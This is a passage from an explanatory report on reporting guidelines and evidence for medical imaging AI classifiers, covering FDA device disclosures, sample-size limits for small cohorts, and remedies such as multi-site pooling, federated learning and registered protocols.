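The best before-and-after evidence concerns the original 2015 TRIPOD statement. Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues (2020), in *TRIPOD statement*, compared 32 articles on prediction models from 2012 to 2014 with 38 from 2016 and 2017, all from seven leading general medical journals. Articles reported an average of 74% of the TRIPOD items before the statement and 76% after it. The 95% interval for the difference ran from a 4-point fall to a 7-point rise. Authors reported 16 items more often after the statement and 17 less often.

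Articles that cited TRIPOD were no more complete than those that did not. Articles in the journals that required authors to follow it (*The BMJ*, *JAMA* and *PLOS Medicine*) were also no more complete than articles in other journals. The five articles with a completed checklist reported 80% of the items, slightly more than the rest, but five articles are too few to show much.

Methods improved more than reporting. The share of articles with a measure of calibration rose from 66% to 87%, and the share with a measure of clinical usefulness, such as a decision curve, rose from 6% to 21%. The samples are small, so the true gain for calibration could be anywhere from a few percentage points to about 40. TRIPOD may not have caused the improvement. Only 11% of the articles after 2015 were about diagnostic models, down from 41%, and statisticians had been urging researchers to assess calibration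 independently of the checklist. These journals also have more statistical reviewers than most imaging journals.

Evidence from the wider literature is mixed on whether studies have improved over time. The metareview of 139 reviews found that the risk of bias stayed roughly stable, despite several influential papers on methods. Spaanderman and colleagues found that scores on both guidelines they used rose slightly from year to year.

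It is too early to know whether TRIPOD+AI will do better. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* reports average adherence of 28% to TRIPOD+AI for 22 machine-learning studies, and 38% to the older TRIPOD for 31 studies with traditional models. The gap may be partly due to TRIPOD+AI having more requirements.

### What the summaries of authorised devices disclose

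*Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, downloaded on 1 March 2026, contained 1,430 devices with final decisions up to 30 December 2025. The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind its decision for most devices.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews the summaries for the 691 devices on the list by July 2023, of which 531 were for radiology.

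| Information in the summary | Devices, of 691 |
|---|---|
| Sample size | 323 (47%) |
| Sensitivity | 166 (24%) |
| Number of sites | 127 (18%) |
| Results by sex, age or another subgroup | 60 (9%) |
| Prospective data | 53 (8%) |
| Patients' race or ethnicity | 31 (4%) |
| A randomised trial | 6 (1%) |
| Patient outcomes, such as survival | 3 (under 1%) |

The median sample size was 300 patients among summaries that gave one, and the median number of sites was four among those that gave it. By the earlier calculations for the example classifier, 300 patients would be enough to estimate the AUC but not calibration. Lin and colleagues' abstract describes the figure as the training sample size, so it may not show how many companies disclosed the size of their test set.

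The low numbers have several causes. Companies obtained clearance for 97% of the devices by showing that they were substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, a route that does not require independent clinical evidence for each new device. The list also includes products that do not diagnose anything, so sensitivity does not apply to them. For example, one of the recalls that Lin and colleagues describe concerned scanner noise loud enough to damage hearing. Companies may also have given the FDA results for each sex and age group that the public summaries omit. The FDA may therefore know more than the table suggests, but hospitals choosing a tool usually do not have this extra information.

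Lin and colleagues also compared devices cleared before 2021 with later ones, because the FDA issued recommendations on transparency and bias that year. The share with results by subgroup rose from 2.5% to 19.3%, and the share with data available online rose from 1.6% to 28.4%, but the share with results from a safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. The recommendations may have helped with subgroup reporting, but the summaries did not become more complete in every respect.

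The FDA authorised 168 machine-learning devices in 2024, and disclosure about them remained patchy. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 15.5% of that year's summaries gave patients' race or ethnicity, and that under a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity. Only 16.7% mentioned a predetermined change control plan.

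Evidence that a device improves patients' health is the rarest kind. The count in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* covers devices authorised up to 5 December 2025. It relies on an automated PubMed search and on links to trial registrations in the FDA's summaries, so it could have missed studies that named the device differently or had no link. Even if it missed several studies for each one it found, the share of devices tested on patient outcomes would still be around 1%.

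Reports of harm do not fill the gap. Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse events for 36 of the 691 devices, including 30 injuries and one death, and most were malfunctions. A missed diagnosis rarely looks like a malfunction. For it to be reported, someone has to discover later that the patient was ill and connect this with the software's result.

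## What the guidance leaves undecided for small imaging cohorts

Some gaps in published studies come from carelessness, but even a careful team cannot answer every question in the guidance with 40 diseased patients from one hospital. Such a team has to choose what to do first and what to leave out, and the guidance offers little help with that choice.

### The example cohort, requirement by requirement

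In the table, "achievable" means the developers of the example classifier can follow the recommendation and get a usable answer. "Too imprecise" means they can follow it, but the result would be consistent with either a good or a poor classifier. "Out of reach" means data from 120 patients at one hospital cannot provide the evidence needed.

| Requirement | Main documents | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
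| Write an analysis plan and document data, code and settings | TRIPOD+AI, FUTURE-AI | Achievable | Takes staff time, not patients |
| Prevent leakage and repeat every development step in resampling | PROBAST+AI | Achievable | Nested cross-validation, split by patient |
| Agree with users whether they need explanations | FUTURE-AI | Achievable | Takes a few meetings |
| Test repeatability | FUTURE-AI | Achievable | About 20 volunteers, scanned twice |
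| Report clinical utility | TRIPOD+AI, PROBAST+AI | Achievable at the 25% threshold | Net benefit is clearly better than calling everyone positive |
| Report discrimination and accuracy | TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI | Too imprecise | AUC 0.77 to 0.93, sensitivity 71% to 93% |
| Report calibration | TRIPOD+AI, PROBAST+AI | Too imprecise | A perfectly calibrated model could show a slope of 0.62 to 1.38 |
| Report results by subgroup | TRIPOD+AI, FDA draft | Too imprecise | Sensitivity on scanner B 47% to 91% |
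| Show the uncertainty of each prediction | FUTURE-AI | Too imprecise | One patient's interval can cover most of the range from 0% to 100% |
| Test whether explanations are correct | FUTURE-AI | Too imprecise | Heatmaps would probably change with the random seed |
| Show that the sample size is reasonable | PROBAST+AI | Out of reach | Ten predictor parameters need about 485 patients |
| Evaluate on external data or at several sites | FUTURE-AI | Out of reach | All the patients come from one hospital |

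Most of the achievable rows depend on how the team works, not on the number of patients. Net benefit does depend on the number of patients, but a small cohort can still be enough to show a large difference. At the 25% threshold, the classifier achieves 65% of the maximum net benefit, with an interval of roughly 50% to 80%, compared with 33% for calling everyone positive. Cross-validated predictions make that interval a little too narrow, but the gap is wide enough that the conclusion still holds. At a threshold of 10%, the classifier was ahead by only about two cases in 120, and the same cohort could not show that it was better.

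### Where the documents stop

FUTURE-AI sets no minimum for anything that small studies struggle with. Lekadir and colleagues discarded the proposals that named specific methods, and in the next round they widened the guideline from medical imaging to all of healthcare. General wording suits a guideline that also covers genomics and mobile health, but none of the 30 practices mentions the number of patients in its title. The two grades depend only on whether a tool is for research or for use, so the list is the same for a study of 120 patients as for one of 120,000.

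For a small team, the hardest entry on that list is evaluation on external data or at several sites, which is highly recommended even for research tools. Lekadir and colleagues make this easier by allowing the external data to be a public reference dataset that represents the task. If the example disease is common, the developers could download such a dataset and test the frozen model on it, after checking for copies of their training scans, but for a rare disease there may be no such dataset.

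In PROBAST+AI, Moons and colleagues let assessors excuse a missing external validation if the development dataset was large, but they do not define "large". Small studies cannot use this exception. A large dataset also does not stop a model from learning to recognize which hospital an image came from, as Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network did despite a dataset of well over 100,000 chest X-rays.

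A small study with careful nested cross-validation gives an imprecise but almost unbiased estimate of performance at its own hospital. A large single-hospital study can therefore earn a better rating than a small one, although neither shows that its model works at other hospitals.

The PROBAST+AI article gives no minimum sample size, so assessors choose their own. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, a 2026 review that used the tool, suggests at least ten patients with the outcome for each candidate variable. Reviews of imaging studies have used other numbers. *Towards clinical application of image mining* (2019) used a cut-off of 100 samples, which it called arbitrary, and noted that the rule of ten would have downgraded most of its studies. *Performances of machine learning algorithms in discriminating sacroiliitis features on MRI*, which covers inflammation of the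 joints at the base of the spine, puts the optimal sample size above 200. The example study would meet the 100-sample cut-off but not the 200-sample one, and would satisfy the rule of ten only if the developers had considered no more than four candidate variables.

### Checklists for radiomics

Two specialist checklists cover radiomics, the practice of building classifiers from features measured on scans. *CheckList for EvaluAtion of Radiomics research (CLEAR)* is a reporting guideline with 58 items, 56 of them essential. It covers leakage thoroughly. Authors should state whether they split the data by patient, image, scanner or institution. They should also use the test data only once and balance the classes only in the training set.

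CLEAR is much less strict about sample size. Authors have to describe how they determined it, and CLEAR lists "based on availability" as one possible answer. The example developers could satisfy the item by writing that they used every patient they had.

Another item, on feature reduction, could mislead developers with small cohorts. It mentions a rule of thumb of at most ten features per instance, where an instance can be a patient. Read literally, that allows 1,200 features for 120 patients. The usual rule of ten is the reverse and allows four.

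*METhodological RadiomICs Score (METRICS)* by Kocak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2024) introduces a tool for scoring the quality of radiomics studies. To set its weights, 42 experts ranked nine categories by importance, and then the items within each category. In a category of N items, an item with a median rank of r gets N + 1 − r points, and the category's weight is divided among its items in proportion to their points. Testing, for example, has a weight of 0.1124 and two items. The experts ranked external testing above internal testing, so external testing gets two of the three points and a final weight of 2/3 × 0.1124, or 0.0749. Only the item for a high-quality reference standard has a higher weight, at 0.0919.

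A small team could use such a ranking, but the weights do not change with cohort size, and METRICS has no item on the number of patients. The closest item covers whether the number of features suits the amount of data. It has a weight of 0.03 and applies only to studies that use tabular data, so a team that trains a neural network directly on 120 scans loses no points under it.

A small single-hospital study can also score very well. Suppose the example developers measure features inside outlines that a radiologist has drawn. Two of the 30 items then do not apply, and the weights of the rest add up to 0.9575. The developers lose 0.1888 of this because they fail the items on external testing, multi-centre data, the number of features and calibration, and share no data, code or model. They therefore score 80.3%, and METRICS labels any score of 80% or more "excellent". Kocak and colleagues call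 the labels arbitrary and want future reviews to validate them, but a paper could quote the label without that caveat.

Reviewers have used both checklists on published work. In *Post-radiotherapy stage III/IV non-small cell lung cancer radiomics research*, three readers scored 11 papers with CLEAR. None reported a sample size calculation or met any of the open science items. *MRI radiomics of pancreatic tumours* found that papers with higher METRICS scores tended to have higher CLEAR scores (correlation 0.73), and that both scores rose with publication year. The rise probably reflects better methods and reporting, but a reader could not tell from either score whether the cohorts had grown.

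### What to leave out when patients are few

Moons and colleagues describe PROBAST+AI's questions as the minimum that an assessor should cover, so none can be dropped. In the companion guide to CLEAR, *Explanation and Elaboration with Examples for CLEAR (CLEAR-E3)*, Kocak, Borgheresi and colleagues (2024) likewise tell authors to follow every item and to answer "not applicable" only where the item's definition allows it.

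The RADAR framework comes closer to setting an order of work. In *ESR Essentials: how to get to valuable radiology AI*, Kemper, Erenstein and colleagues (2024) describe its seven levels of evidence for a radiology tool. Reliability is level 1, accuracy is level 2 and cost-effectiveness is level 6, and calculating the cost-effectiveness of a tool that fails the first two is of little use. They also recommend a quick look at every level at the start, because a problem at a higher level can make an accurate tool useless. However, RADAR does not rank the statistical measures within each level, and no studies had been designed around it when they wrote.

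By the same logic, the developers of the example classifier should complete the achievable rows of the table first. They should report the AUC, the sensitivity and a calibration plot, all with intervals, so that a later team can combine these results with its own. They could leave out the expected calibration error and the heatmaps, which would mostly show noise. They should publish the counts for each scanner without concluding that the scanners differ.

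### Remedies and the evidence for them

#### Pooling hospitals

More patients would solve more of the problems in the table than any technique would. Suppose five other hospitals each have 120 similar patients. The developers could train on five of the six hospitals, test on the remaining one, and repeat this until each hospital had been the test site. *An evidence informed framework for artificial intelligence in rare breast cancers* (Alshreef, 2026) recommends this design, called leave-one-institution-out validation, because it makes it easier to detect when a model has learned features specific to a hospital.

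Each training set would contain 600 patients, enough for the ten-parameter model, which needs 485. The six test hospitals would supply 240 diseased patients, and the interval for a sensitivity of 85% would narrow to about 80% to 89%. That interval assumes that the classifier works equally well at every hospital. If its sensitivity were 95% at one hospital and 70% at another, the difference between hospitals would matter more than the average.

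Pooling diseases is riskier than pooling hospitals. Researchers sometimes combine several rare cancers in one model to get more patients, and Alshreef warns that the overall figure can then hide failure in one of them. If a model finds 95 of 100 patients with one cancer and 2 of 10 with another, its pooled sensitivity is 88%. Alshreef therefore asks for separate results and calibration for each subtype where feasible.

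#### Federated learning

Hospitals that cannot share scans can train a model together without moving them:

1. A central server sends the same starting model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients and returns the changed parameters.
3. The server averages the parameters, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more patients.
4. The server sends out the averaged model, and the cycle repeats.

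If a hospital with 120 patients returns a value of 0.4 for one parameter and a hospital with 360 returns 0.8, the weighted average is 0.7.

*Federated learning in medicine* (Sheller et al., 2020) tested federated learning on brain tumour scans from ten institutions. The model reached 99% of the quality of one trained on the pooled scans. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati et al., 2022) trained a model to outline glioblastoma, a rare brain cancer, on 6,314 patients from 71 sites. It was 33% better than a model trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons target. Most of that gain probably came from having more patients, which is the reason to use the method. Both studies concerned outlining tumours, so they are indirect evidence for a diagnostic classifier.

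Hospitals that use federated learning still have to define the disease in the same way. Nobody can inspect all the scans to find a patient who attended two hospitals, and the parameters that hospitals return can reveal some information about their patients.

#### Features from pretrained models

Developers can use a network that others have trained on a large collection of images to turn each scan into a list of numbers, then train only a small model on those numbers. *Diagnosis support systems for rare diseases*, a 2020 review, considers this kind of transfer learning particularly suitable for small training sets. But a typical network produces several hundred numbers for each scan, so a plain regression on all of them would overfit 120 patients as badly as one on several hundred measured features.

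The evidence that transfer learning helps is mixed. Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, found that starting from a network trained on everyday photographs brought little improvement on two large medical imaging tasks. Those tasks had far more images than the example cohort of 120 scans, where transfer may help more. Alshreef cautions that success in common cancers does not prove that a transferred model is safe for rare ones.

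Pretraining is another possible source of leakage. If the example hospital contributed scans to a public archive used for pretraining, the pretraining data may include some of the 120 patients. Pretraining without their diagnoses probably has a smaller effect than ordinary leakage, but the features could still fit these patients better than new ones. Developers should check the list of pretraining datasets. If the provider does not publish one, they can test on patients scanned after the model's release.

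#### Fewer parameters and shrinkage

A cohort that supports two or three parameters can still support a simple model. Alshreef recommends choosing a few clinically plausible features in advance and comparing any complicated model with a simple baseline. *Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality* (2021) advises researchers to ask whether the sample can support the proposed application before they limit the model's complexity. The example developers could choose lesion volume and texture before seeing any results instead of searching 1,000 features.

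If a larger group has published a classifier for the same disease, another option is to adapt it. Data from the 120 patients could be used to test the classifier and fit the two parameters needed to recalibrate it.

Shrinkage is less dependable. By the formula used earlier for overfitting, a regression with ten parameters and 120 patients would need its log-odds multiplied by about 0.74, which turns a prediction of 90% into roughly 84%. But 0.74 is an average over many possible cohorts, and the factor that the developers' own cohort needs may differ. *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (2026) cites an earlier paper by Riley and colleagues which, according to its title, found that methods of this kind produced unreliable models, especially in small samples.

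#### Synthetic images

A generative model can produce artificial scans of diseased patients to enlarge the training set. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (2021) reports that such models have successfully produced images of rare conditions.

*Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*, mentioned earlier, provides the strongest example. The study added synthetic bone scans to a small training set from one centre and tested the resulting classifier on patients from that centre and four other sites. The AUC rose by an average of 33% for signs of cancer in the bones and 5% for signs of cardiac amyloidosis. However, the generator had been trained on scans from 9,170 patients, so the synthetic images brought in information from a much larger cohort. The example cohort has only 40 diseased patients from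 which a generator could learn.

Alshreef adds that generated scans can look realistic while distorting the disease, or can reproduce the marks of a particular scanner. Developers also have to train the generator on the training patients alone, because it could otherwise pass details of the test patients to the classifier. Synthetic patients do not belong in the test set, because they would make the results look more precise without adding any real patients. With 400 of them, the interval for a sensitivity of 85% would shrink to about 81% to 88%.

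#### Registered protocols

Registering an analysis plan before the study takes almost no effort, and small studies benefit most. If a team tries 20 versions of a classifier, all with a true AUC of 0.85 and independent errors, the highest observed AUC would average about 0.93 with 120 patients and 0.88 with 770. Versions tested on the same patients make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but it is still larger in small cohorts.

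*Creating strong predictive models in oncology* (2026) lists registering the analysis plan as the first step towards a reliable model and getting a large enough sample as the second. Registration also leaves a public record of studies that researchers never publish. This matters because positive results heavily predominate in radiomics, as Kocak, Borgheresi and colleagues note.

#### Claims limited to feasibility

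A team can also claim less. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images*, a 2026 study of rare neurological diseases, reports that all 200 test images were classified correctly but describes the work as a proof of concept. Each disease had 40 test images, so the confidence interval for each was 91.2% to 100%. The researchers note that this interval may be too narrow, because the dataset had no patient identifiers and several images could show the same person. If the 40 images of one disease came from 8 patients and each patient counted as one observation, the lower limit would be 63%.

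The example cohort can support some modest claims. The lower confidence limit of the AUC is 0.77, so the scans almost certainly contain information about the disease. The hospital could not use 14 of its original 163 scans, which suggests that 5% to 14% of future scans would be unusable. The developers can also report how often two radiologists agreed on the diagnosis. These figures would help someone plan a larger study.

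Developers can also claim less by limiting the classifier to the hospital that built it. In the United States, Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued for a separate legal framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Gottlieb would neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. A hospital using its own classifier would still have to test it on its own new patients.

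### Should teams build models on so few patients?

In *Importance of sample size on the quality and utility of AI-based prediction* (2025), Riley and colleagues argue against developing models from small datasets. They advise researchers to look for more data first, according to HealthManagement's summary, *The Impact of Sample Size on AI Prediction Models*. Models developed from small samples change each time developers retrain them, and their probabilities can be so inaccurate that treating everyone, or nobody, would be better for patients. A small test set can make such a model look ready for use.

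The argument also concerns waste. Moons and colleagues count 381 prognostic models for covid-19 from the first 15 months of the pandemic, and they blame poor research practice for much wasted effort. *Ten quick tips for computational analysis of medical images* (2023) notes that early proof-of-concept studies on small datasets often failed when others tested them on external data. Each of these models used patients' data and researchers' time, and some led other teams to use more of both.

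Defenders of small studies reply that research has to start somewhere. Kocak, Borgheresi and colleagues accept some leeway in study design for new methods that later research can test more thoroughly, although they blame a lack of shared standards for much poor work in radiomics. Lekadir and colleagues also want flexibility for tools at an experimental stage. Hospitals are unlikely to join a six-hospital consortium, and funders are unlikely to pay for one, until someone has shown that the scans contain a signal.

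Critics can answer that the second step seldom follows, since only 22% of the tumour studies that Spaanderman and colleagues reviewed had tested their model on external data. They can add that a first study does not have to produce a model. The example developers could publish their labelled scans, or the features measured from them, and let a larger group build the classifier. Defenders can best respond that the harm comes from what researchers claim and what they leave unpublished. A registered study of 120 patients that reports its intervals and shares its 120 predictions does not mislead readers, and later researchers can pool it with others.

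For a common disease, the critics have the stronger case, because more patients are available. If the example hospital scans 120 patients a quarter, it will see another 770 in about 19 months. Those patients would be enough to establish the classifier's calibration at that hospital, though not whether it works elsewhere. Such a team has little reason to present a model developed on its first 120 patients as a diagnostic tool.

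Recruiting enough patients to validate a classifier can take years when the disease is rare. Alshreef uses a common definition of a rare cancer, fewer than 6 new cases a year per 100,000 people. In a country of 10 million, if a disease has 1 new case a year per 100,000 people, there are 100 new patients a year. A validation study of 770 patients, a third of them with the disease, would need every new patient in the country for more than two and a half years, in addition to the patients used to train the model. At 1 case per million, it would take about 26 years.

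The two sides largely agree here. According to HealthManagement's summary, Riley and colleagues accept that a model for a rare disease can have clinical value if its developers are open about its uncertainty. Alshreef asks teams without an external cohort to report the best test they could manage, such as a test on patients from a later period or on scans from a changed scanner, or a silent trial in which the classifier runs on new patients but doctors do not see its output. These tests are weaker than external validation, and Alshreef insists that authors not treat its absence as a minor limitation.

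The guidance does not settle who applies the exception for rare diseases. Moons and colleagues suggest that funders use PROBAST+AI's criteria to review grant applications and that ethics boards use the tool to check proposals. Reviewers who answer its sample size question strictly would stop most studies of rare diseases before they began, while lenient reviewers would approve the small studies of common diseases that Riley and colleagues object to. PROBAST+AI has no separate standard for rare diseases, so each funder and ethics board has to decide whether rarity excuses a small sample.
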